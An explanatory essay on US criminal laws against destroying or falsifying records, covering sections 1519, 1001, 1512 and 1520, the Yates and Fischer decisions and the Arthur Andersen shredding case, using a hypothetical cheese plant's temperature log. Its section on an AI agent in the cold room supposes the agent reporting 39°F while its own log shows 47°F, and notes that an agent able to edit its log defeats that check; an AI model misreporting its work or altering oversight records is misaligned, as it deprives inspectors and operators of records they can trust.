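# Criminal penalties for destroying or falsifying records, and what supports trust in records kept by AI agents

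## Why would anyone believe a record kept by the party it is about?

A self-kept record is a party's record of its own conduct, such as a factory's temperature sheets or a company's accounts. Regulators, auditors and courts depend on such records because they seldom have another account of what happened, and United States criminal law sets penalties for record-keepers who destroy or falsify them. A record-keeper, the party that makes and holds the record, can be a person, a firm or, more recently, an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps). The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, and nobody can imprison one. Whether its records deserve the same belief depends partly on what the threat of punishment contributes to the reliability of records kept by people and firms.

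A hypothetical plant makes soft cheese and stores it in a cold room that must stay at or below 40°F. Every morning at six, a worker reads the thermometer, writes the figure on a sheet and initials it. A government inspector comes once a year. She can read the thermometer herself that day, but for the other 364 days she has only a binder of entries, and nobody outside the plant saw anyone write them. Every figure is at or below 40°F, as the owner would like, and she has to decide whether the figures are true.

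### Why the inspector has only the binder

A yearly visit would be frequent by American standards. Federal law directs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect high-risk food plants at least once every three years and other plants at least once every five. FDA has missed those targets since fiscal year 2018, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The requirement covers about 75,000 domestic plants, and FDA counted an average of 8,353 domestic inspections a year from 2018 to 2023. If FDA spread those inspections evenly, each plant would get one every nine years. In practice, FDA inspects high-risk plants more often, and the pandemic lowered the average. But the count also overstates completed inspections, because it includes attempts in which an investigator arrived and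 could not inspect, for instance because the plant was not operating that day. Attempts made up nearly a third of the domestic inspections that FDA counted toward its targets.

FDA also could not easily send more investigators. A routine domestic inspection takes one to four days and costs about $14,900 on average, or $28,600 at a high-risk plant. Food Safety News' *Government Accountability Office finds problems with FDA inspection rates* (2025) reported that the agency had 432 investigators for food plants at home and abroad in July 2024. There are some 125,000 foreign plants besides the domestic ones.

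Workplace safety inspectors are also scarce. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has one inspector for every 84,000 American workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026). The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions that campaigns for more inspectors, counts five per million workers, or one for every 200,000, and estimates that they would need 191 years to visit every workplace once. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* repeats the figure. The two counts presumably include different inspectors. By either count, inspectors are absent from a workplace nearly all of the time, and the employer's own injury records have to cover those periods.

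Even a much larger inspectorate could not observe past conditions. An inspector who arrives at seven o'clock on July 14 cannot measure what the temperature of the cold room was at six. FDA's *Procedures for the Safe and Sanitary Processing and Importing of Fish* (1995), the rule that changed how the agency oversees seafood, says that an inspection gives a "snapshot" of a plant and that the agency has to assume what conditions were like before and after. The rule required processors to identify the hazards in their own work, monitor the controls against them and routinely record the monitoring. In 2011 Congress extended this approach to most other food, in a law that GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) describes as giving industry the primary responsibility for safe practices. Regulators designed the system around companies' own records, rather than adding them to make up for a shortage of inspectors.

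### From necessity to belief

Courts faced the same problem much earlier, with shopkeepers' books. A merchant sues a customer for goods delivered, the customer denies receiving them, and the only evidence is the merchant's own ledger. In 1852 the Supreme Court of New Jersey stated the common-law principle that a party may not "make evidence for himself", and described the admission of account books as an exception that courts had created out of supposed necessity. Briggs (1929), in *Accounting Records as Evidence*, traced that necessity to England, where a party could not testify in his own case and most shopmen had no clerk who could testify for them. Parliament saw the danger of such evidence and restricted the use of shop-books in 1609. In *Pratt v. White* (1882), the Massachusetts court reasoned that daily transactions are so many and so small that nobody can expect witnesses to them,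 and the same reasoning would apply to the cheese plant.

A court or an inspector might consult a record kept by the party it is about out of necessity, but that is no reason to believe it. The record needs some support other than the keeper's word, and there are four possible sources.

One reason to believe such a record is that it is kept routinely. Business records are an exception to the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove what they assert. The drafting committee's notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, which appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), attribute the reliability of business records to systematic checking, to habits of precision that come from regularity, to the experience of businesses that rely on the records, and to an employee's continuing duty to be accurate.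 The worker at the cheese plant reads the thermometer at six whether or not anything has gone wrong. On most mornings he doesn't expect an inspector to ever care about that day's figure, so he has no reason to misstate it.

The drafters used *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) to illustrate the limits of relying on routine. After a collision at a railroad crossing, the train's engineer gave an account of the accident. He later died, and the railroad's trustees offered the account in their own defense. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the report served litigation rather than the running of the railroad. The lower court had gone further, calling the statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark, dissenting from that decision, objected that by this reasoning there was "hardly a grocer's account book which could not be excluded". He had a point, since nearly every record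 in some way serves the person who keeps it. The drafters chose to admit routine records but let the judge exclude any that the circumstances suggest are untrustworthy.

The keeper also needs accurate figures for its own use. Most businesses cannot operate for long without them, according to the evidence treatise *§ 33.10 Business Records*. A grocer who invents debts will soon not know who owes him money. The owner of the cheese plant wants to know when the cold room is warm, because warm cheese spoils. But this is a weaker reason to trust records that a firm keeps mainly because a regulator requires them, since the owner can know the real temperature while the binder shows a different one.

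Cross-checks with other records depend less on the keeper's good will. In one case that Briggs collected, a federal court admitted workmen's time cards because they tended to verify the entries that a bookkeeper had made from them. In some states, a customer who had settled his own account by the merchant's books could testify that they were correct, which is good evidence because a customer has every reason to notice an overcharge. Judges also looked for signs within the books themselves. A New Jersey court would not let a jury see a book that showed several years of charges against one person, with no entries for anyone else in between. The inspector at the cheese plant can similarly compare the binder with the repair company's invoices, the electricity bills and the laboratory's tests of the cheese, and she can notice if 300 consecutive entries are in the same ink. The value of a cross-check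 depends on who made the other record, so an invoice from an outside repairman is better evidence than a second sheet that the same worker filled in.

### Punishment as the backstop

The remaining reason to trust the record is that falsifying it can be punished. Many of the relevant crimes are forms of obstruction, which means interfering with an investigation or proceeding. Prosecutors generally have to prove a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning that the accused had the knowledge or intent that the offense requires.

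On an ordinary morning this threat makes little difference. The room is at 38°F, and the worker would write 38 even if there were no criminal law. But suppose the compressor fails on the night of July 13. At six the thermometer shows 47, and a week's production may have to be thrown out. The worker still checks the thermometer out of routine, but he now knows that this entry matters. He and the owner have both seen the true temperature, so the plant no longer needs an accurate record for its own use. Cross-checks may catch a false figure, but only if the inspector thinks to ask for the invoices and the plant did not repair the compressor itself. The remaining reason not to write 39 and save the price of the cheese is what will happen to the two of them if somebody finds out. Punishment is a backstop in the sense that it matters when the keeper has a motive to lie and the other supports have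 failed. How much it matters depends partly on the detection probability, which is the chance that someone discovers a given falsification and punishes it.

It is fair to doubt how much criminal penalties add to trust in a record. The drafters' list of what makes business records reliable doesn't include them. The drafters had doubts even about the oath, which exposes a lying witness to prosecution for perjury. They wrote, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office text, that swearing witnesses was "perhaps less effective than in an earlier time". Habit and self-interest may account for nearly all the reliability of ordinary business records, which the rule was written for and which people mostly have little reason to falsify. But the inspector is reading the binder because of a few bad mornings, and habit and self-interest help her least with those.

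### Destroying, falsifying and leaving out

Under the federal food rules in eCFR's *Requirements Applying to Records That Must Be Established and Maintained*, a food plant's monitoring records must contain the actual values observed. The entries must be accurate and indelible, and the person doing the work must make them at the time and sign or initial them. The plant must keep the records for at least two years and show them to an official who asks.

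If the manager shreds the July sheets the week before the visit, that is destruction, which also covers deleting or discarding a record so that nobody can read it later. Falsification, from here on, covers false entries, alterations and the omission of something the record must contain. The worker makes a false entry if he writes 39 when the thermometer shows 47, and the manager alters the record if he changes a true 47 to 39 in August. The plant falsifies the record by omission if it leaves out the reading for July 14 and any note that the compressor failed, even if every figure in the binder is true.

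An inspector can notice some of these wrongs more easily than others. A missing month is conspicuous, and she can draw her own conclusions from it, but a false 39 looks like every other line. Whether she notices an omission depends on what she expects to find. A daily sheet with no line for July 14 has an obvious gap, while a list of equipment failures with one failure missing does not. An omission can be more misleading than it seems, because readers treat the absence of an entry as information. Under the federal rules of evidence, if a record omits something it would ordinarily include, a court may take that as evidence that the thing did not happen. An Iowa court that Briggs cites accordingly set a higher standard for an account offered for that purpose, requiring it to be both regular and exhaustive.

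### An AI agent in the cold room

Suppose now that the plant puts an AI agent in charge of the cold room. The agent queries the temperature sensor, adjusts the compressor, books repairs and fills in the daily sheet. The developer is the firm that trained the underlying AI model. The operator, here the cheese company, is the firm that uses an agent built on that model.

This arrangement produces two records instead of one. The agent log is the surrounding software's record of the agent's steps, such as a 6:00 request to the sensor, the number that came back, and the text the agent then wrote to the sheet. The agent report is the agent's own account of what it did, such as a line stating that the room stayed within limits overnight. The report corresponds to the worker's handwritten entry, while the log is more like a chart recorder, whose pen traces the temperature on a drum regardless of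 what anyone would like it to show. If the log has 47 for July 14 and the report has 39, the inspector has caught a discrepancy that she probably could not have caught with the human worker, who left no separate record of what he saw on the dial.

However, she should not treat the log as outside evidence. It holds only what someone configured the software to capture, and a faulty sensor will put a wrong number in it. The cheese company stores the log and could edit or delete it, so for her it is also a record kept by the party it is about. And if the agent can write to the log files, the log is no longer an independent check on the agent.

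The existing rules don't fit the agent's report well. The food rule calls for the initials of "the person performing the activity", and on July 14 no person performed it. The evidence rules define a declarant, the maker of a statement, as a person. The problem goes beyond drafting, because a threat of punishment works only on an identifiable keeper who knows that the entry is false, has something to lose, faces a real chance of getting caught, and chooses in response to the threat. A worker filling in the sheet by hand can meet that description. Every part of it is open to question for the agent, including whether agents make false entries at all and whether any penalty would change what they write. The law can still punish the company and its managers, but they may not have known what the agent wrote.

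The inspector can still ask for the repair invoices, and she now has a log to compare with the sheet. She needs to know how much of her trust in the old binder depended on the penalty faced by the man who initialed it, and how much of that trust she loses when no court can punish the keeper that wrote the entry.

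## What do the laws against destroying and falsifying records forbid?

If the worker at the cheese plant writes 39 when the thermometer shows 47, several federal criminal laws might apply. The broadest is section 1519 of Title 18, the main federal criminal code. It can apply before any investigation has begun, although its heading in the U.S. Code (2011), *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, makes it sound limited to people already under investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Congress passed the law in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had destroyed documents about its client Enron.

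### Section 1519, element by element

The accused must have altered, destroyed, mutilated, concealed, covered up or falsified something, or made a false entry in it. This plainly covers shredding sheets, altering figures and entering a false 39. It covers omissions less clearly, because none of the verbs means leaving something out. A prosecutor would have to argue that the gap made the whole record false, which is hard if the gap is a visible blank.

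The act also has to succeed. *Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cites the case of a defendant named Katakis, who meant to delete some emails. The court upheld his acquittal because prosecutors had not proved that he deleted them. It also held that moving emails into a "deleted items" folder did not count as concealing them.

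The accused must have tampered with a record, a document or a "tangible object". A temperature sheet is clearly a record or document, and the Ninth Circuit has held that reports written by police officers are too. The Supreme Court had to decide what "tangible object" means.

Prosecutors must then prove a guilty mind, which for this offense has two parts. First, the accused must have acted knowingly, which in federal criminal law usually means he was aware of what he was doing, whether or not he knew it was illegal. A worker who misreads the dial and writes 39 in good faith has not knowingly falsified anything. A manager who suspects that the figures are invented and deliberately avoids asking is at greater risk of conviction. The Ninth Circuit refers judges to a further instruction on deliberate ignorance, which allows a jury to treat someone who avoided learning the truth as if he had known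 it.

The accused must also have intended to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, the "proper administration" of some other matter that belongs to a federal department or agency, or a bankruptcy case. This intent is usually the hard part to prove. The worker may have written 39 to get the cheese past the inspector, but he may also have done it to hide from the owner that he left the cold-room door open. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, obstruction need not be his only or main purpose, as long as it was a substantial one. If he was thinking of both the inspector and the owner, a jury can convict him. If he thought only of the owner, section 1519 does not apply, even though the false entry also misled the inspector.

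He need not know that the matter is federal. If he meant to mislead the inspector, it is no defense that he thought she worked for the state rather than the FDA.

Section 1519 can also apply even if no one has opened an investigation, because it covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter. The model instruction accordingly refers to an actual or contemplated investigation. The manager who shreds the July sheets because an inspector might ask for them one day can be guilty even if no visit is scheduled. The statute doesn't specify how definite the manager's expectation has to be, and much of the criticism of the law starts with that omission.

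Anyone who does all this can get up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both, with no minimum sentence. The law's word "whoever" includes companies as well as people, though nothing suggests that it includes an AI agent.

### The neighboring offenses

Section 1001, *Statements or entries generally* in the U.S. Code (2011), forbids lying to the federal government, including by making or using a document that one knows contains a false entry. The lie must be material, meaning roughly that it could influence the official decision it bears on. The accused must have acted "knowingly and willfully", and courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. But prosecutors do not have to prove an intent to obstruct anything. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the matter involves terrorism or certain sex crimes.

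Section 1001 is poorly suited to prosecuting someone who quietly destroys a record. It covers concealing a material fact only by a "trick, scheme, or device", and shredding a file may not amount to one. The section also exempts what parties to a court case and their lawyers submit to the judge, presumably because litigants routinely contradict each other and many could otherwise be suspected of a crime.

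Section 1512 protects evidence in an "official proceeding". Subsection (b) forbids threatening, corruptly persuading or misleading another person to get them to withhold or destroy a record, and subsection (c) forbids destroying a record directly. Both carry up to 20 years in prison.

An "official proceeding" is narrower than a federal "matter". The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, lists proceedings before federal courts, grand juries, Congress and, where the law authorizes them, federal agencies. Several courts have required something more formal than a "mere investigation". Justice Kagan (2015), dissenting in *Yates v. United States*, used this distinction to explain why sections 1512(c)(1) and 1519 overlap without duplicating each other. An FBI investigation is a matter within a federal department's jurisdiction, but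 courts have not treated it as an official proceeding, so only section 1519 protects the evidence. In a federal lawsuit between two private companies, section 1512(c)(1) applies but section 1519 ordinarily does not, because a court is not a department or agency.

Section 1512(c) also requires that the accused acted "corruptly", a word whose meaning Justice Barrett has called unsettled. One appeals court reads it as acting dishonestly and with an improper purpose, and another as acting with "consciousness of wrongdoing". According to the Congressional Research Service, appeals courts have agreed that a charge under section 1512(c)(2) requires a link to a particular proceeding, which the accused must have known his conduct was likely to affect. The proceeding need not have started. Section 1519 does not use the word "corruptly", and the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction for it does not include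 the requirement of a link to a particular proceeding.

Section 1520, the last of the group, applies only to accountants. Those who audit companies with publicly traded securities must keep their workpapers, the notes and calculations behind the audit, for five years. When the section was new, the Justice Department described failing to keep them as a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Under the text in FindLaw's *Destruction of corporate audit records* (2024), a violation must be knowing and willful, and the section does not reduce any other legal duty to keep documents.

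| Offense | Act | Required state of mind | Must the accused foresee a proceeding? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 1519 | Destroying, altering, concealing or falsifying a record | Knowingly, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal matter | No, though he must have some actual or possible federal matter in mind | 20 years |
| § 1001 | Making or using a materially false statement or document, or hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme | Knowingly and willfully | No | 5 years (8 in some cases) |
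| § 1512(b)(2) | Threatening, corruptly persuading or misleading someone else into withholding or destroying a record | Knowingly, with intent to keep evidence from an official proceeding | Yes | 20 years |
| § 1512(c)(1) | Altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing a record, or trying to | Corruptly, with intent to impair its use in an official proceeding | Yes | 20 years |
| § 1512(c)(2) | Impairing evidence in some other way, or trying to | Corruptly | Yes | 20 years |
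| § 1520 | Failing to keep audit workpapers for five years | Knowingly and willfully | No | 10 years |

### *Yates* and the fish

An officer boarded John Yates's commercial fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico, found red grouper below the legal size, and told him to keep them apart from the rest of the catch until the boat returned to port. Yates had a crew member throw them overboard. A jury convicted him under section 1519, on the theory that fish are tangible objects and that he had destroyed them to impede a federal investigation. The judge sentenced him to 30 days in prison.

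The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority held that "tangible object" means only an object used to record or preserve information. They pointed to the section's heading, which mentions only records, and to its place in the code, after several specialized provisions. Two of the section's verbs, "falsifies" and "makes a false entry in", make no sense when applied to a fish. Congress had also passed section 1512(c)(1) in the same act, and its ban on destroying any "other object" would have been largely redundant if section 1519 already covered every object. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought the section's nouns, verbs and heading together showed that the object had to resemble a record or document.

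Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, thought a tangible object was "an object that's tangible". Lower courts had applied section 1519 to a corpse and a cement mixer, and courts in many states apply similarly worded evidence-tampering laws to guns, drugs and deer antlers. She saw nothing odd in a list of verbs that don't all go with every noun. Her best argument was about blame: throwing illegal fish overboard to escape a fine is as bad as shredding the log of the catch to escape it. After *Yates*, section 1519 covers only the second.

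She was probably right that the line is arbitrary in terms of blame, but it does little harm to record-keeping. The statute still protects the binder at the cheese plant and the drum of a chart recorder, since the drum's purpose is to preserve information. Prosecutors will need a different statute if the owner throws out the spoiled cheese before the inspector can test it.

### *Fischer* and the word "otherwise"

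The second limit concerns section 1512(c)(2). Paragraph (1) forbids corruptly altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing a record. Paragraph (2) applies to anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" an official proceeding. Read by itself, paragraph (2) would cover nearly anything that hinders a proceeding.

Prosecutors read paragraph (2) this way after January 6, 2021, when a crowd broke into the Capitol and interrupted the joint session of Congress that was certifying the presidential election. They accused Joseph Fischer of entering the building and getting into a physical confrontation with police. They charged him with six crimes that carried maximum sentences of six months to eight years. They also charged him under paragraph (2) with obstructing an official proceeding, which carried a maximum of twenty years, although he had not touched any document. In *Fischer v.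 United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that paragraph (2) covers only impairing, or attempting to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding.

Chief Justice Roberts illustrated the reasoning with a zoo sign that tells visitors not to pet, feed or yell at the animals "or otherwise disturb them". Someone who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla has not broken the rule, even if the smell disturbs the gorilla, because the examples give the general phrase its meaning. If paragraph (2) covered every kind of obstruction, Congress would have had no reason to spell out paragraph (1). Paragraph (2) would also have covered many other obstruction offenses for which Congress had set much lighter penalties, and could have exposed lobbyists and activists to decades in prison.

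Justice Barrett, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, answered that "otherwise" means "in a different manner". She argued that criminal statutes often overlap and that the word "corruptly" would already protect people who lobby lawfully.

The decision matters less for people who falsify records than it did for Fischer. Paragraph (1) covers tampering with an existing record but does not mention making a new false one. The Supreme Court gave creating false evidence as an example of what paragraph (2) still covers. It also said that paragraph (2) protects witness testimony and intangible information, so the evidence need not be on paper.

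### Offenses tied to a required record

Obstruction charges all depend on how the accused meant to affect someone else's inquiry. Many regulatory statutes don't require proof of that intent. They require an industry to keep certain records and make it a crime to falsify them. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a record that the Act requires, with up to six months in prison. The Clean Water Act similarly punishes material false statements and tampering with a monitoring device, with up to two years for a first conviction. Section 1520 also belongs in this group, but it punishes failing to keep the record at all.

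False-records offenses, like the one in the workplace safety law, are often easier to prove than a violation of section 1519. For example, a worker might stop going to the cold room out of laziness and write 38 every morning from his desk, with no thought of the inspector. A charge under section 1519 would probably fail because he did not intend to influence a federal matter. Under a false-records offense, the prosecutor would need to show that the law required the record, that the entry was false, and that the worker knew it was false. Data from the badge reader on the cold-room door might prove most of that. Even if the room was at 38 on some of those mornings, the entries would be false because, by initialing them, he claimed to have taken readings that he never took.

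The regulation also defines a complete and accurate record. In an obstruction case, the two sides can dispute whether a missing reading is significant. If a rule requires a reading every day, a missing one at least breaches the rule, and a prosecutor can use that breach to support the case.

These offenses cover only records that the law requires, so they don't cover a false note in a manager's private diary. Many also carry short sentences, though section 1520 allows up to ten years. Where a statute says "willfully", as section 1520 does, the prosecutor must again prove something about the accused's attitude to the law, even if not about his plans for an investigation.

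### Three acts by one employee

Suppose a clerk at the cheese plant looks after the electronic copies of the temperature sheets. The food rules require the plant to keep them for two years, and each January she deletes any that are older. She knowingly destroys records, which is the first element of section 1519, but she has no federal matter in mind, so she commits no crime under any of the sections in the table.

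In February she hears that the FDA is asking about illnesses linked to the plant's cheese. Nobody has sent a subpoena. She deletes the sheets for the months in question so that investigators will not find them. Section 1519 fits this conduct almost exactly. Section 1512(c)(1) fits only if she foresaw an official proceeding, such as a grand jury or a trial, because the FDA's questions may not yet be formal enough to count as one. If her manager persuaded her to delete the sheets with such a proceeding in mind, the manager could face a charge under section 1512(b). Section 1520 does not apply because she is not an auditor.

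Two variations change the answer. If she only drags the files to a folder for deleted items and they stay there, *Katakis* suggests that she has not violated section 1519, at least in the western states. Section 1512(c)(1) could still apply if she had a proceeding in mind, because it expressly covers attempts. Suppose instead that some files reach their two-year limit in February and she deletes them as usual, having heard the news but without connecting it to her routine. She is innocent under the text of section 1519, but she may have trouble persuading a jury, because jurors usually have to infer intent from timing, and she deleted the files after hearing the news.

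In March she notices that the sheet for July 14 has no reading. She fills in 38, dates the entry July 14 and adds the initials of the worker who was on duty. If she does this to satisfy the investigators, she has made a false entry under section 1519. The entry probably also violates section 1001 if it is material and she knew that making it was unlawful. If she expects the sheet to go before a grand jury, she has created false evidence, which section 1512(c)(2) covers after *Fischer*.

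It would not help her much if the room really had been at 38. The entry would still falsely show that someone took a reading at six that morning and wrote it down, and the FDA wants to know whether anyone was checking as well as what the temperature was. She could have written the figure in March, marked it as a late entry, and explained where she got it. She would then have falsified nothing, though the plant would still have broken the rule that workers must record readings when they take them.

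### Is section 1519 too broad?

Well before *Yates*, Treasury & Risk's *The SOX Provision That Could Blindside Your Company* (2012) reported that corporate lawyers were increasingly concerned by how much the section covered. "SOX" is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that contains the section.

One problem is vagueness. A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The unclear word in section 1519 is "contemplation". Firms routinely throw out old papers, partly so that the papers cannot embarrass anyone later. Suppose the owner of the cheese plant adopts the two-year schedule partly because, as he tells the clerk, fewer old records mean fewer questions. He is contemplating some federal matter in a loose sense, and he hopes to influence how it goes. It is hard to believe that Congress wanted to make it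 a felony for him to follow a retention period that the food rules allow, but the words of section 1519 do not clearly exclude him.

The usual reply is that the intent requirement narrows the statute. A person who sets out to impede an investigation has fair warning, even if the statute's outer limits are unclear. Kagan added that a broad law is not necessarily ambiguous, and that section 1519 is both very broad and very clear. Her argument is persuasive about "tangible object", the phrase she was interpreting, but less persuasive about "contemplation", where both the intent and the thing intended are unclear.

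The other part of the worry is that the law covers too much conduct and punishes it too heavily. The four justices in the *Yates* plurality objected to a possible 20-year sentence for tampering with any object that might be evidence of any federal offense. Justice Kagan dissented but agreed with them about the policy, calling section 1519 "a bad law" whose high maximum gives prosecutors too much leverage and sentencing judges too much discretion. A comparison with section 1001, the false-statements law, supports her. In 1948 the drafters of the revised federal code cut its maximum from ten years to five, to match comparable offenses. A false temperature entry meant to mislead the FDA can now carry a maximum of five years or twenty, depending largely on which section the prosecutor chooses.

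Kagan also gave the best replies. She pointed out that the plurality's description of the section omitted the intent requirement and the absence of a minimum sentence. Congress tends to set a high maximum and no minimum when the same crime can be grave or trivial, so that judges can distinguish between cases. Yates got 30 days. Prosecutors do not seem to use the section freely either. In *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, TRAC, a group that compiles federal enforcement data, reported 12 prosecutions in fiscal 2025 as of March.

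The 20-year maximum may still give prosecutors leverage, even though sentences are light and charges are rare. A defendant facing it may plead guilty to a lesser offense, and the figures on sentences and charges would not show that the threat influenced his plea.

Overbreadth also has a constitutional meaning, which concerns laws that cover protected speech. In *Fischer*, an appeals judge objected on this ground to the wide reading of section 1512(c)(2), which might have covered lobbying and peaceful protest. The objection is much weaker against section 1519, which applies only if someone tampers with a record or something similar.

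Section 1519's breadth is most troubling when it is applied to destroying records, because people discard documents every day for good reasons, and whether doing so is a crime can depend entirely on what they were thinking. A worker who knowingly makes a false entry, such as writing 39 when the reading is 47, rarely has an innocent reason, and a narrower statute could still forbid such entries.

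## What happened in the Arthur Andersen case, and how did the law change?

Section 1519 did not exist in October 2001, when auditors at Arthur Andersen began shredding their files on the energy company Enron. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms, and Enron was its largest American client, paying it about $58 million in 2000. An auditor's files are self-kept records too, because they show how well the auditor did its job. Andersen's files on Enron covered accounting that the firm's own experts considered a "black-and-white" violation of the rules.

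### From the first reminder to the last shredding

The dates come mainly from the Supreme Court's 2005 opinion, *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (Justia), and the government's December 2004 brief, *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States* (Department of Justice). The brief gives only the government's side, but it agrees with the opinion on most of the events.

Enron's chief executive resigned unexpectedly on August 14, 2001. Two weeks later, after a newspaper article suggested improprieties, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened an informal investigation. Andersen had already paid $7 million in June to settle SEC charges over its audits of another client, Waste Management, and it was under an order not to break the securities laws again. In September, Andersen's senior staff discovered that the firm's Enron team had let Enron combine the results of four entities in a way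 that hid losses at some of them. They also found a $1.2 billion error in Enron's favor.

On October 9, Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer at Andersen, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day Michael Odom, a partner in Houston, urged 89 employees at a training meeting to comply with the firm's document retention policy. Under that policy, auditors kept the papers that supported the final audit opinion and destroyed the rest, including drafts and handwritten notes. Odom said that if they destroyed something as part of normal policy and a lawsuit was filed the next day, "that's great", because whatever might have interested somebody would be "gone and irretrievable".

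The policy also barred destruction when litigation was threatened. The Enron team had not been following the policy. On October 12 Temple logged the Enron matter in the firm's computer system as a government investigation. Minutes later she emailed Odom to suggest that he remind the team of the policy.

Enron announced a $1.01 billion charge against its earnings on October 16. The SEC sent the company a letter the next day asking for documents, and Andersen had a copy by October 19. Temple told the firm's crisis team on October 20 to make sure to follow the policy. On October 23 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, gave his whole team the same instruction. The team destroyed nearly two tons of paper and tens of thousands of emails and other electronic files.

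Some of their colleagues saw the danger. A supervisor in Portland, Oregon, refused to let his team clean up its files. On October 26 another partner told Duncan that this "wouldn't be the best time in the world" to shred documents. Five days later Duncan picked up a document with the words "smoking gun" on it and began to destroy it in front of one of the firm's own forensic investigators, who warned him to keep such documents. By then the SEC had opened a formal investigation. The shredding continued until November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. Duncan's secretary then emailed the team, "No more shredding", and explained that the firm had been "officially served".

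Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2. Andersen reported the destruction to the SEC and the Justice Department on January 4, 2002. According to the government's brief, a grand jury indicted the firm on March 7. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) gives March 14, the day the charge became public. Duncan pleaded guilty in April, and the firm went to trial. After seven days of deliberation, the jurors said they were deadlocked. The judge urged them to keep trying, and three days later, in June 2002, they convicted Andersen. The sentence was five years' probation and a $500,000 fine, which was about what Enron had paid the firm in fees every three days.

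### Why the charge was persuasion

Prosecutors charged Andersen under section 1512(b)(2) with corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding, or to alter or destroy them. They did not charge it with destroying documents. In 2001 that section made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to persuade someone else to shred papers in anticipation of a federal proceeding, but no part of it forbade shredding them oneself. In *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, business professor John Hasnas concludes that prosecutors accused Andersen of persuading its staff to do something legal.

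The government disputed this. Section 1505 already made it a crime to obstruct a pending agency proceeding, and most of the shredding took place after Andersen knew about the SEC's inquiry. But Andersen argued that an informal inquiry was not a proceeding, and the Supreme Court never decided whether it was. Section 1512(b) may have looked safer to prosecutors because it did not require the proceeding to be under way, so they could rely on the formal investigation that everyone expected even if the informal inquiry didn't count.

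The government also defended the distinction between persuading others to destroy records and destroying them alone. Its lawyers wrote that Duncan destroyed a few boxes by himself, while his team destroyed nearly two tons. They were right that organized destruction does more harm, but that hardly explains why Congress would have wanted it to be legal for one person to destroy a few boxes.

The jury may have convicted Andersen over advice to edit a memo, rather than over shredding. On October 16, Temple advised Duncan to edit an internal memo about Enron's earnings announcement to remove language suggesting that Andersen thought the announcement was misleading. Hasnas thinks the jury convicted the firm solely because of this advice, but he relies on an interested party's account, Andersen's own motion for an acquittal or a new trial.

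### The reversal

On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of the judge's instructions to the jury. Under the usual instruction in that part of the country, people acted "corruptly" only if they were knowingly dishonest and meant to "subvert or undermine" a proceeding. At the government's insistence, the judge removed the dishonesty requirement and added the word "impede". The judge also told jurors they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful".

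Chief Justice Rehnquist found it "striking how little culpability the instructions required". Anyone who persuades someone to withhold information from the government impedes it in the dictionary sense, even if they do nothing wrong. His examples were a mother who suggests that her son use his right to remain silent and a lawyer who advises a client to withhold privileged documents.

The crime therefore depended on the words "knowingly ... corruptly persuades". Rehnquist read "knowingly" as applying to the whole phrase, so the persuader must be conscious of doing wrong. He must also have a particular official proceeding in mind, though it need not have started as long as he foresees it.

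A document retention policy is ordinarily lawful, even though, as Rehnquist acknowledged, companies adopt such policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager who tells employees to follow a valid policy under ordinary circumstances is not corruptly persuading anyone. But Andersen's circumstances in October 2001 were not ordinary, and the same instruction can be lawful or criminal depending on what the person giving it knows and intends.

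The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding Andersen innocent, and a properly instructed jury might well have convicted. Temple's notes, her computer entry and the warnings to Duncan are evidence that people at the firm expected an SEC investigation and had reason to know they should keep the files. The government argued that the faulty instruction made no difference because the proceeding everyone feared was so obviously the SEC's. But the first jury almost failed to agree, even though it had to find so little to convict under the instructions it was given.

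### Did the indictment destroy the firm?

By the time of the reversal, there was almost no firm left to retry. Andersen had 28,000 partners and employees in the United States before its troubles. When it closed its public auditing practice at the end of August 2002, fewer than 3,000 remained. Hasnas put the number at about 200 in 2005, most of them processing claims against the firm.

Andersen's collapse was already far along before the verdict. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported in May, during the trial, that the firm had lost many clients and was selling parts of its business to rivals. Under SEC rules, a felony conviction would disqualify Andersen from auditing public companies unless the agency granted a waiver, and the SEC would not promise one. Andersen's lawyers had called an indictment a death sentence for this reason. Companies that needed an auditor to sign their next accounts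 could not safely wait for the verdict.

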